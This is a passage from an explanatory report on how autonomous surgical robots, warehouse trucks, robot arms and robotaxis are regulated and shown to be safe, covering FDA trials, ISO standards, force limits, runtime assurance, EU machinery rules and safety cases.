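| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a particular task | 4 | 3 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Generates a plan for the patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 | 3 |
| 4–5. High and full autonomy | Makes most or all decisions during the operation | 0 | – |

Forty-four of the robots came to market by 510(k) clearance and five by De Novo classification. Six of the seven robots above Level 1 had clinical data, compared with fewer than a third of those at Level 1. The numbers are small, but they suggest that makers usually have to test more autonomous robots in patients.

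The three Level 3 robots mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. Level 3 doesn't necessarily mean high risk, since a mistake by a hair-transplant robot is less dangerous than one by a surgeon using a Level 1 robot near the heart. Researchers disagree about the levels, and *Surgery 4.0* puts bone milling at Level 4 because the robot removes the bone by itself once the surgeon has approved the plan.

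*Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a January 2026 review, still used this count, which omits Ottava and everything else authorised after 2023. The review lists suturing as an example of what Level 3 robots can do, but none of the three robots counted performs suturing.

The public record contains little about machine learning. Lee and colleagues found it in the FDA submissions for two of the 49 robots. Makers of three others advertised it on their websites, although the FDA's summaries didn't mention it. A buyer therefore can't tell from those summaries whether the agency examined the advertised feature.

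### Aquablation

In Aquablation, a robot called AquaBeam removes part of an enlarged prostate with a high-pressure jet of salt water. The surgeon inserts the probe, maps the prostate with ultrasound and marks the tissue to remove. The robot then moves the jet along and around the probe to remove that tissue while the surgeon watches. Lee and colleagues class AquaBeam as Level 2. In a statement carried by DOTmed, its maker, Procept BioRobotics, called it the first robot with "autonomous tissue removal" for this condition.

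AquaBeam had no predicate, so Procept applied for De Novo classification in April 2017, and the FDA granted it that December. The main clinical evidence was WATER, a randomised trial that compared AquaBeam with the standard operation, in which a surgeon removes prostate tissue by hand with a heated wire loop.

*WATER versus WATER II 5‐year update* describes a trial that enrolled 181 men aged 45 to 80 at 17 centres. Aquablation was used on 116 men, and the other 65 had the standard operation. Neither the men nor the staff who assessed them afterwards knew which treatment each man had received. The main measure of benefit was the improvement in a 35-point urinary symptom score after six months. Aquablation met the requirement that its result not be worse than the standard operation's by more than a set margin. The main safety measure was the share of men who had a lasting minor complication,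 or any more serious one, within three months.

| Result | Aquablation | Standard operation |
|---|---|---|
| Main safety measure | 26% | 42% |
| Lasting minor complications | 7% | 25% |
| Loss of ejaculation | 10% | 36% |
| Time spent removing tissue | 4 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Length of the operation | 33 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Symptom improvement after two years | 14.7 points | 14.9 points |
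| Symptom improvement after five years | 15.1 points | 13.2 points |

*Complication Profile and Safety Outcomes of Aquablation in the Management of BPH* shows that the safety advantage came from fewer lasting minor complications, which were incontinence and problems with erection or ejaculation. The rates of more serious complications were similar. The robot was therefore clearly better at preserving sexual function, but the trial didn't show that it prevented dangerous events. If a particular injury happened to none of 116 men, its true rate could still be as high as 2.6% under the 3/n rule.

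The later results depend on very few patients. *Treatment Algorithm for Management of Benign Prostatic Obstruction* gives a three-year retreatment rate of 4.3% for Aquablation (about five men) and 1.5% for the standard operation (about one man). After five years, the comparison favoured Aquablation. *A Narrative Review of Robotic Aquablation in Benign Prostatic Hyperplasia Care* reports that 6% of the Aquablation group (about seven men) and 12.3% of the other group (about eight men) had needed further treatment, which can include drugs.

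WATER included only men with prostates between 30 and 80 millilitres. Procept tested Aquablation on larger prostates, up to 150 millilitres, in a second trial of 101 men, but that trial had no comparison group. In WATER, one of the 116 men who had Aquablation needed a blood transfusion. In broader groups of patients, some with much larger prostates, 2.1% to 2.5% needed one.

The FDA created a new class II device type for machines like AquaBeam. The special controls in FDA's *Classification of the Fluid Jet System for Prostate Tissue Removal* include animal tests for injury to nearby tissue and clinical tests of side effects and symptom relief, so later makers cannot rely on bench tests alone. In August 2024 the agency cleared Procept's next model, HYDROS, as substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Earlier surgical devices were also cleared through chains of such comparisons,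 but this chain starts from a device tested in a randomised trial.

### Robots that mill bone

In a hip replacement, the surgeon has to hollow out the thigh bone so that the implant fits. Robodoc is a robot developed in the United States to mill this cavity. The surgeon first plans the cavity on a CT scan, approves the plan, fixes the leg in place and matches the bone's position to the scan. The surgeon then supervises the milling and can stop the robot.

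*Primary and Revision Total Hip Replacement Using the Robodoc System* (Bargar, Bauer and Börner, 1998) reported a trial at three American hospitals that compared 65 hips milled by the robot with 62 prepared by hand after a year. X-rays showed that implants in the robot group fitted better and sat closer to the intended position. Scores for pain and function were no better, and the robotic operations took longer and caused more bleeding. Three thigh bones broke during surgery in the manual group and none in the robot group. Surgeons in Germany, where the robot was already on sale, had used it for 900 hip replacements without breaking a thigh bone.

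A German trial had less favourable results. Honl and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of Robotic-Assisted and Manual Implantation of a Primary Total Hip Replacement*, randomly assigned 154 patients to robotic or manual surgery. The system failed in 13 of the 74 robotic operations, and the surgeons finished those by hand. Among the 61 patients whose robotic operation was completed, 11 later dislocated the new hip, compared with 3 of 80 in the manual group. Eight of the 61 needed another operation because of dislocation or a severe limp, and none of the manual group did. When the surgeons reopened these hips, they found that a tendon that helps stabilise the joint had torn.

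The robot could thus mill an accurate cavity while the operation as a whole left patients worse off. Neither a bench test of milling accuracy nor a count of broken thigh bones would have revealed this, so a robot that performs part of an operation needs a trial that measures how patients recover. These results come from an early machine and the surgical technique used with it, and current bone-milling robots may not have the same problem.

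The FDA cleared Robodoc through the 510(k) route in 2008, more than ten years after the American trial began, and cleared its successor, TSolution One, by the same route in 2015. This shows that 510(k) clearance can involve clinical trials.

### The Johns Hopkins gallbladder experiment

AquaBeam and Robodoc follow a shape that the surgeon approves before cutting starts. Safety then depends on whether the shape is right, which is the surgeon's responsibility, and on how closely the robot follows it, which engineers can measure. When a robot chooses its own movements from camera images, engineers have no approved shape to compare them with.

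*SRT-H* (Kim and colleagues, Johns Hopkins University, 2025) describes a robot of this kind, built on research hardware from the da Vinci. The team trained it by imitation learning, in which a model learns to reproduce movements demonstrated by people. One part of the system uses camera images to choose the next instruction in ordinary language, such as to grip the gallbladder or move an arm to the left. Another part turns the instruction into movements. If the robot misses its grip, the first part can issue a correction.

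The researchers tested the robot on one stage of gallbladder removal, in which the surgeon clips and cuts the duct and artery attached to the organ. This stage involves 17 tasks. The robot completed all of them without human help on eight pig gallbladders it had not seen before.

Eight successes in eight attempts is a strong research result but weak evidence of safety. The 3/n rule is too rough for so few attempts, but solving (1 − p)⁸ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit, so the failure rate, p, could be as high as 31%. The organs were also outside the body, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing, and they came from pigs, not from people with inflamed or scarred gallbladders. The robot didn't perform the dissection that exposes the duct and artery, during which a surgeon can mistake the main bile duct for the one to cut.

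Surgeons injure the main bile duct in roughly 4 of every 1,000 keyhole gallbladder removals. By the 3/n rule, a robot would need to perform about 750 operations without such an injury to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. If a surgeon was ready to intervene during those operations, the result would not show how safe the robot is alone.

Before a trial in people, the developers would have to freeze the software version, test it in live animals, show that the robot stops or hands over control when the anatomy is unusual, and get the FDA's permission to run the trial. Research since 2025 includes *SurgVIL* (2026), which uses open-source videos of operations to train surgical robots, and *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026), which tests a more modest role for the robot, handling the loose thread while a surgeon stitches. Surgeons still control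 operations in hospitals, according to Nordqvist's *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (2026).

The regulatory route for a robot like this isn't settled. Lee and colleagues mention speculation that the FDA would put Level 4 and 5 robots in class III, which would require premarket approval. The agency scheduled a workshop on autonomous and remotely operated devices for December 2 and 3, 2026, according to FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026).

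In August 2026 the FDA also published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, including foundation models. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*, the agency proposes assessing a device's competence on benchmarks without patients and then confirming the results clinically. For a surgical robot, the benchmarks could include thousands of simulated or animal operations, which would expose common mistakes at low cost. The clinical stage would still have to be large enough to detect rare injuries, which for bile duct injuries means hundreds of patients.

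## Limits on force, speed and distance in warehouses

Unlike a surgical robot, a warehouse robot seldom needs to touch anyone. Its maker can therefore fit a separate system that stops it before it reaches a person, or limit its speed and force so that contact causes no injury. Either measure lets people work near the robot even though nobody has proved that its navigation software is correct.

### Why the navigation software can be wrong

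Most driverless warehouse trucks have two control systems. The main computer maps the building, picks a route and steers around obstacles. It may run a learned model that changes with every update. The other system is a laser scanner, a small controller and the brakes. The scanner sweeps a flat beam across the floor. If anything enters the protective field, a zone ahead of the truck, the controller cuts the drive power and applies the brakes, and the main computer can't override it.

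Even if the navigation software drives a truck at somebody once an hour, the truck hits that person only when its scanner system has already failed. The first collision or near miss reveals the failure, and staff take the truck out of service. The truck therefore can't have more of these collisions than its scanner system has dangerous failures, however bad the navigation is. An assessor needs to know how often the scanner system fails, and doesn't have to assess the navigation software.

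The argument works only if the scanner detects everyone at risk, the truck has room to stop, and a stationary truck is harmless. Warehouses can usually meet these conditions, but roads can't. A car that stops suddenly on a motorway may cause a crash, and a car in a city would hardly move if it stopped for every pedestrian near its path.

### Performance levels

ISO 13849-1, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), grades the reliability of safety functions in five performance levels, from *a* to *e*. Each level is a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the function unable to protect anyone. A scanner fault that stops a truck for no reason is a safe failure and doesn't count.

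| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them (hours) | Failure-free hours needed to show it by testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 30,000 |
| *b* | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 | 300,000 |
| *c* | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million | 1 million |
| *d* | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million | 3 million |
| *e* | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million | 30 million |

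The last column applies the 3/n rule to the highest rate in each range. Makers calculate the rate from the failure records of the parts instead of running such tests. They can do this because a safety function has few parts and each does something simple. If a single chain of sensor, controller and brake valve fails dangerously once in 30 years of continuous use, its rate is 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or level *b*. The same parts can reach level *d* if there is a second chain that can stop the truck alone, and self-tests find most faults before both chains fail. The maker must also guard against causes that could disable both chains together, and follow set procedures for writing and testing the safety software.

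A thousand trucks that each run 6,000 hours a year accumulate 6 million hours annually. At the highest failure rate allowed by level *d*, one safety function would fail dangerously about six times a year across that fleet. With good navigation software, few of those failures would hurt anyone, but the maker cannot count that toward meeting the standard.

The failure rate doesn't include dangers that a working scanner can't detect. A scanner mounted at shin height will miss a load sticking out from a shelf at chest height. The designer has to find these dangers in the risk assessment, and an assessor who checks only the calculations won't notice them.

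### The standard for driverless trucks

ISO 3691-4 applies this method to driverless industrial trucks, including autonomous mobile robots. *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a guide by the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, counts 27 safety functions in the 2020 edition, most with a minimum performance level. Detecting people and controlling the brakes require level *d*, while the parking brake requires only level *b*. The 2020 edition sets no level for steering.

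The older European standard required the detection system to send a signal that would allow the truck to stop. ISO 3691-4 requires the truck to stop before its rigid parts or its load touch a stationary person. The assessor therefore has to test the scanner, controller and brakes together on a loaded truck. The test objects are an upright cylinder 70 millimetres across, which represents a leg, and a thicker cylinder lying on the floor, which represents a fallen person.

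The safety assessment also depends on the building. With more than half a metre of clearance on both sides and ahead, a truck may travel at its rated speed as long as its detection is active. If it must mute detection, for example to dock at a conveyor, it may go no faster than 0.3 metres per second in the same space, and the area needs floor markings or extra warnings. Moving a rack so that the aisle becomes narrower can therefore invalidate the assessment, even if the truck hasn't changed.

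ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the final draft of the current edition, does not cover public areas, public roads, severe climates or dangerous loads such as acid or molten metal. TÜV Rheinland notes that the 2020 edition did not cover people who walk towards a truck or step sideways into its path.

### A protective stop in numbers

A truck's stopping distance is

distance = v × t + v² / (2a),

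where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the braking deceleration. Take a truck that travels at 2 metres per second, a little faster than a person walks. The scanner needs 0.1 seconds to register an obstacle, and the controller and brakes need another 0.2. The truck covers 0.6 metres in that time. If it then brakes at 1.5 m/s², it needs another 1.33 metres, which makes 1.93 in all. With an allowance of about 0.25 metres for measuring error and brake wear, the protective field has to reach at least 2.2 metres ahead.

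A person walking towards the truck shortens the gap while the truck brakes. The last column assumes the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the speed designers commonly use.

| Truck speed | Distance to stop | Distance needed if a person walks towards it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 0.12 m | 0.92 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.63 m | 2.2 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.9 m | 4.5 m |

A 2.2-metre field therefore protects a person who is standing still in the truck's path, but not one who steps out close in front of it. If somebody steps out from behind a rack one metre ahead, the truck will still be moving at about 1.7 metres per second when it hits them. The employer has to address this risk by slowing trucks at blind corners or separating their routes from footpaths.

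The calculation also depends on the floor. If spilled oil halves the deceleration, the stopping distance rises to about 3.3 metres, more than a metre beyond the field, even when the safety controller works perfectly.

### Robot arms and mobile robots

Factories traditionally put robot arms behind a fence, with a gate that cuts the power when opened. The main standard for these arms is ISO 10218. According to RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025), the first part of the standard is for the robot's maker and the second is for the integrator, the company that installs the arm with its gripper and surrounding equipment. This division matters because the maker doesn't know how the arm will be used, and so can't assess the dangers an integrator might add, such as a blade.

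The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 made the requirements for safety functions more specific and added cybersecurity. According to the American standards institute ANSI (*ISO 10218-1:2025*), it also divides robots into two classes with different requirements and includes a test of the maximum force that a robot in the lower class can exert. The revision incorporates the rules for people and robots that share a workspace, which ISO had published separately as ISO/TS 15066. The second part of the standard doesn't apply in places accessible to members of the public or adults who aren't at work, according to ISO (2025). A robot arm that meets this part in a warehouse would need a new assessment before it could stack shelves in a supermarket that is open to shoppers.

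The United States adopted the previous edition as ANSI R15.06 and was working on a new version when the revision appeared. A separate American standard, R15.08, covers industrial mobile robots. Its first part (2020) is for manufacturers, and its second (2023) is for integrators, who set up the robots at a particular site. The standard includes mobile bases that carry an arm, a combination that creates dangers neither machine has alone. For instance, the arm can reach beyond the base's protective field or tip the base over when it lifts something at full stretch.

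### How hard a robot may touch someone

Where people and robots work side by side, a protective field would stop the robot constantly. The alternative is to let the robot touch people but limit the force and pressure of the contact. ISO/TS 15066 based its pressure limits on experiments at the University of Mainz in Germany. Researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and increased the pressure until each volunteer said it began to hurt. The force limits came from a separate review of earlier research.

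| Body area | Pressure limit (N/cm²) | Force limit when trapped (N) | Force limit for a brief knock (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the forehead | 130 | 130 | None given |
| Breastbone | 120 | 140 | 280 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 110 | 220 |
| Back of the weaker hand | 190 | 140 | 280 |
| Shin | 220 | 130 | 260 |

A force of 140 newtons is about the weight of 14 kilograms. The limits for a knock are twice as high because the person can move away. The document does not apply these higher limits to the head, so designers have to keep the robot away from people's heads.

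To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the designer treats the body as a spring. The highest permitted speed is

v = F / √(μk),

where F is the force limit and k the stiffness of the body part. The term μ combines the moving masses of the person and the robot, m₁ and m₂, as m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂). For the chest, the document gives a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kilograms. If the robot's moving mass is 10 kilograms, μ is 8 kilograms, and a limit of 280 newtons allows 0.63 metres per second.

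That speed applies when the part of the robot that makes contact is broad and padded. If the robot strikes the breastbone with a gripper corner of 0.2 square centimetres, the doubled pressure limit of 240 N/cm² allows only 48 newtons, and the permitted speed drops to 0.11 metres per second. An arm that is acceptable with a foam-covered gripper can therefore be unacceptable with a screwdriver.

These limits are better supported than most figures in robot safety because they come from measurements on people. But the volunteers were healthy adults, and the limits may be too high for someone frail. Each pressure limit is the 75th percentile of the recorded pain thresholds, so about three quarters of the thresholds were at or below it, and many workers would feel some pain at the limit. The designers accepted this because pain normally starts well before injury. The limits also cover only the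 contact itself, so a push gentle enough to meet them could still knock someone off a ladder.

### Runtime assurance

The scanner on a warehouse truck is a simple case of runtime assurance, in which a small verified monitor watches a complex controller and takes over when the controller is about to do something dangerous. Aviation has a standard for this, ASTM F3269, which ASTM first published for drones in 2017 and later extended to other aircraft. It describes an arrangement with four main parts:

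- **The complex function** flies the aircraft. It may be a neural network or other software that nobody can fully verify.
- **The safety monitor** compares the aircraft's state with fixed limits, using inputs that engineers have checked separately.
- **The recovery function** performs a simple manoeuvre, such as a climb, a return to base or a parachute landing.
- **The switch** hands control to the recovery function when the monitor detects that the aircraft is about to break a limit.

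Engineers verify the last three as rigorously as the danger requires. The US Air Force has used a similar system on F-16 fighters since 2014. When the system calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot.

The hard part is deciding when to switch. The monitor must act while the recovery can still succeed, so the limit must include the distance the recovery needs. A drone that flies at 20 metres per second, reacts after half a second and slows at 5 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop, so its monitor must intervene at least that far from the edge of the permitted area. If engineers add too much margin, the monitor will interrupt safe flights, and operators will want to turn it off.

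Runtime assurance also requires that a simple program can recognise the danger, and that the recovery is safe from every state the machine can reach. A simple program can check distance, speed, height and force. A wheeled truck can recover by stopping, but a robot that balances on two legs may fall on someone if its power is cut, so it needs its own standards.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend runtime assurance together with hardware safeguards in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots that run on learned models. They point out that the filters that screen a language model's text don't check whether a movement is physically safe. A monitor on the robot can check this without understanding the instruction that led to the movement.

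### Employers in the United States

No American agency approves warehouse robots in advance, so the integrator usually checks these calculations in its risk assessment, sometimes with a testing lab. Committees of makers, integrators, users and other specialists write the standards by consensus, and companies follow them because customers and insurers ask them to.

OSHA can enforce general rules on machine guards and on cutting the power before maintenance. For other robot hazards, it relies on the employer's general duty to keep the workplace safe. To prove a breach of that duty, OSHA must show that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. A published industry standard helps OSHA show that the hazard was recognised and could feasibly be reduced, because it describes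 the hazard and how to control it. A fleet can operate for years before an OSHA inspection without any official reading its risk assessment.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, will replace the current EU machinery rules on January 20, 2027. Makers won't get a period when they can choose between the two, according to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. For most machines, the maker will still check its own design and sign its own declaration. If the maker follows standards the EU has officially recognised, authorities presume the machine meets the requirements those standards cover.

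The regulation lists higher-risk machinery in two groups, Part A and Part B. According to minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, a notified body must be involved for Part A products, but the maker of a Part B product can declare compliance itself if it fully applies recognised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* summarises the six categories in Part A. Four are conventional, such as vehicle lifts. Another covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions, and the last covers machines with such systems built in. For these machines, the outside assessment covers only the learned safety system.

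Using a neural network to navigate doesn't in itself mean a truck needs outside assessment, if the truck relies on a conventional scanner to stop. If the maker replaces the scanner with a camera and a network that recognises people, the truck may need assessment, because the safety of everyone nearby now depends on that network.

Whether a safety system needs assessment by a notified body may depend on what "self-evolving" means, which the regulation doesn't define. Intertek (2025), a testing company, asks whether the term covers only systems that continue to learn in use or also those that learn during development and then stay fixed. Most commercial systems are fixed. Under the narrow reading, a maker could let a fixed person-detection network control the brakes without that assessment. The broad reading fits the regulation's purpose better, because a fixed network is just as hard to verify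 by counting component failures. The Commission is preparing guidance, which won't be legally binding, but its drafting group hadn't fully agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions by October 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

The regulation also requires the maker to set the limits of the machine's safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change those limits in a way that could create danger, even while the machine is learning. A self-evolving, autonomous machine must not perform "actions beyond its defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at any time. Its software-based safety systems must record data on their decisions, and the maker must keep that data for a year.

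### What the 2026 AI Act amendments changed

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, including AI in the safety components of machines. Until 2026, makers of these components had to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, stopped most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. Their subjects will include risk management, training data, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents.

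EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, explains that the Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements still apply in the meantime. Makers avoid a second assessment under the AI Act and, until machinery standards for AI exist, can use standards written for that act to support their declarations.

Trade unionists object to the delay. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake for people. A colleague steps out from behind boxes, the system doesn't recognise them, and no record shows the driver or a safety representative why. Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

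Machinery would have had to wait until August 2028 even if it had stayed under the AI Act, because the amendments that moved it out also postponed the act's requirements for AI in other regulated products to that date. The objection about records is stronger. The Machinery Regulation requires some of these systems to keep data, but only so that the maker can prove compliance to a national authority that asks for it. That provision doesn't give the injured worker or the safety representative access to the data.

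The amendments also narrowed one part of the AI Act's definition of a safety component. AI performs a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software meant solely for convenience, automation or better performance doesn't meet that test, but it can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone. A maker could argue that a bad route planner endangers nobody while the scanner works, which would make the planner's legal status depend on how good the scanner is.

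### Harm from doing the wrong task

All these methods protect people from being hit, crushed or trapped. They work because those injuries depend on speed, distance and force, which simple devices can measure. A robot can stay within every limit on these and still put a leaking drum of acid beside a drum of bleach, leave a pallet across a fire exit, or send the wrong medicine to a hospital. If the scanner detects no one in the protective field, the monitor will not stop the robot from doing so.

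In a conventional warehouse, the employer controls this risk by leaving the robot very few choices. The truck carries closed containers between fixed stations, and someone has decided beforehand which goods may go where. The rule about a "defined task" assumes that kind of machine. Feng and colleagues describe how a harmlessly worded instruction can still lead a robot that runs on a learned model into a dangerous action, because the danger lies in the surroundings. "Put this on the stove" is harmless if "this" is a pan and dangerous if it is a plastic bowl. A force limiter would allow either action, so evidence that the limiter works does not show which action the robot will take.

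## Safety cases

A robotaxi company may have crash records, scenario test results and brake failure calculations. Each covers a different danger, and somebody has to judge whether together they cover enough. A safety case sets out that judgement in writing so that other people can check it.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

The UK's rule for military aircraft, *RA1205 Issue 8*, gives the usual definition of a safety case as one or more claims, a structured and explicit argument, and a supporting body of evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the car stops for people on marked crossings". Evidence is a record such as a test report. The argument is the set of reasons why that evidence is enough to support the claim.

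The writer of a safety case starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until evidence can directly support each one. Many steps also depend on assumptions, for example that no street on the route has a speed limit above 40 km/h. A good case states these assumptions, so that if the city raises a speed limit, engineers can find every claim that depended on the old one.

A company may keep thousands of pages of evidence and give the regulator a summary. *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), by the British vehicle-engineering company HORIBA MIRA, proposes that such a summary describe the vehicle and its operation, the safety analysis, the tests, the maker's safety management and the argument that connects them. Writers can also start from templates, such as the standard argument patterns for autonomous systems in the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous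 Systems in Complex Environments*. Templates help writers remember known dangers, but someone who only fills one in may overlook what is unusual about a particular vehicle.

### A robotaxi at a pedestrian crossing

Suppose a company claims that its robotaxis pose no unreasonable risk to people using marked crossings on streets with speed limits up to 40 km/h. A car could hit someone there because it makes a bad driving decision, or because a part fails and it can't stop. The company writes a claim about each of these dangers, and a third about injuries in real traffic, as a check for dangers it has overlooked.

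| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The car yields to people on the crossing or about to step onto it | Scenario tests on a track and in simulation | The tests resemble the crossings on the route |
| The car can still stop if its main brakes fail | Hardware failure analysis | No single fault disables both braking systems |
| The service injures pedestrians no more often than human drivers do | Miles driven | The new software is at least as safe as the versions that drove the miles |

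Under the braking assumptions of UN Regulation No. 157, a car travelling at 40 km/h needs 14.2 metres to stop. The scenario tests have to show that the car recognises a person about to cross when that person is more than 14.2 metres away, in daylight, at night and in rain. If the car succeeds in all 300 of 300 independent track runs, the 3/n rule puts its failure rate in runs like these below one in 100. The tests don't show how often such situations arise on the route, so they can't provide an injury rate.

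For the second claim, suppose the main brakes fail once in 100,000 hours, and the backup fails one time in 10,000 when the car needs it. If the two fail independently, the car loses both once in a billion hours. But if one main-brake failure in every hundred also disables the backup, perhaps because both draw power from the same cable, the car loses both about once in 10 million hours, 100 times as often as if the failures were independent.

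The third claim needs a human benchmark. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers in its areas have about 0.34 injury crashes with pedestrians per million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 9 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A new company won't have those miles before launch, so it has to rely on the other two claims at first. Driving those miles can later reveal dangers that nobody listed, but the crash rate is an average over all streets, so it can't show that the car stops at one awkward crossing beside a school.

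No formula combines these three results into one probability. A reviewer has to judge whether the claims cover the ways a person could be hurt, and this tree omits one. A remote worker advising a robotaxi could tell it to proceed while someone is still crossing. The brake analysis wouldn't reveal that danger, and neither would scenario tests that leave out remote workers.

### From reactors and oil platforms to UL 4600

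Safety cases developed in industries where one accident could kill many people and every plant was different. After a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, Britain began to license civil nuclear sites, and operators came to justify the safety of their plants to inspectors in writing. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded that operators should have to demonstrate the safety of their own installations, because following detailed rules was not enough. Since 1992, British law has required offshore operators to submit a safety case. Railway companies had to produce safety cases from 1994, when Britain was privatising its railways, until 2006, when certificates based on safety management replaced them.

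Unlike an oil platform, which stays in one place and changes slowly, a robotaxi fleet may get new software every few weeks. Each update can undermine evidence that the company gathered with the old version.

Carmakers first used safety arguments to address faults in a car's electronics. The guidelines that an industry working group published in 2019 covered only the safety case required by ISO 26262, the standard for such faults, according to MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024). The group later extended its work to Level 4 and 5 vehicles, which can cause harm without any fault, for instance by misjudging what a pedestrian will do.

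UL 4600, which the American standards body Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, covers the whole safety case for an autonomous product. It lists what the case has to address, including sensor limits, maintenance, misuse and the behaviour of other road users, and calls for independent assessment. It does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a particular track test. NHTSA included UL 4600 among the "process measures" in its 2020 framework for automated driving but did not make it compulsory.

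### Waymo and Aurora

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the company's readiness reviews, and in 2023 Waymo explained how it builds a safety case on those reviews. The case's main claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo supports it with claims about the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and how the service is run. Reviewers check whether the argument covers the main claim and whether each piece of evidence is sound.

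Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, published its safety case framework in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: that the vehicles are safe when everything works, that they stay safe when parts fail, that they can withstand misuse and unavoidable events, that Aurora corrects the problems it finds, and that the company is trustworthy. The last claim covers matters such as staff training and the freedom to raise concerns.

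In April 2025 Aurora announced it had completed its safety case for driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston, and began the service soon afterwards. Texas didn't require anyone outside the company to approve the case. Both companies have published their methods and some results, but not all the evidence behind their claims. Outsiders can therefore judge whether the frameworks are sensible, but not whether the completed cases are convincing.

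### UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26

On June 24, 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved two technically very similar sets of requirements for automated driving, each under a different treaty. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the 1958 treaty serves type-approval countries such as Japan and the EU's members, which recognise each other's approvals. The 1998 treaty also includes the United States, China and Canada, and its regulations are templates that don't bind a country until it writes them into its own law.

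No. 185, the version under the 1958 treaty, isn't in force yet. On July 30 the United Nations (2026) notified governments that No. 185 would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object by the end of January 2027. It therefore can't meet the timeline in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, which reported in June that the rules should take effect in about a month.

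Both instruments cover systems from Level 3 upwards. The maker first has to show that it has a safety management system, meaning processes for finding, reducing and tracking risk from development until the last vehicle leaves service. The authority audits this system. According to a proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, the authority has to check, among other things, that the company's safety policy assigns responsibility and describes how the company involves its staff in a culture of safety. An audit can confirm that engineers have a way to report a dangerous fault, but not that the car is free of such faults.

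The safety case covers the vehicle itself. The maker describes the system and its design domain, explains how it controls each hazard, and supports its claims with evidence. Another person or team must review the case independently. The January draft of No. 26 didn't specify whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company, according to comments by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States.

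The evidence has to come from simulation, track tests and public roads, and the maker has to show that each test method is credible. For simulation, the draft even called for the qualifications of individual staff. The Alliance objected that assessors should judge the simulator's output instead. Credentials are weak evidence that a simulator is accurate, but they help where there is no physical test to compare it with. The draft also allowed authorities to run their own confirmatory tests but didn't require them to.

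After approval, the maker must monitor its vehicles and report "critical" and "significant" occurrences, and each vehicle must carry a safety data recorder. The Alliance complained that one reporting threshold, an injury needing "medical attention", could cover someone who went to a pharmacy for a bandage.

The system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft attached no numbers to its performance requirements. The Alliance argued that nobody can yet measure the human-driver standard, and preferred to rely on the absence of unreasonable risk until research provides a way to do so. But the draft put no number on unreasonable risk either, so dropping the human-driver standard would give the authority even less to compare the vehicle with.

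Researchers are trying to measure competent driving. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a method in which expert assessors rate people's driving to establish acceptable ranges for quantities such as the distance to other cars. Researchers would have to extend the method to cover many more scenarios and Europe's different driving cultures. Until they do, makers will explain and defend their own interpretation of the standard, as the proposed guidance recommends.

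### Why the drafters set few pass-or-fail tests

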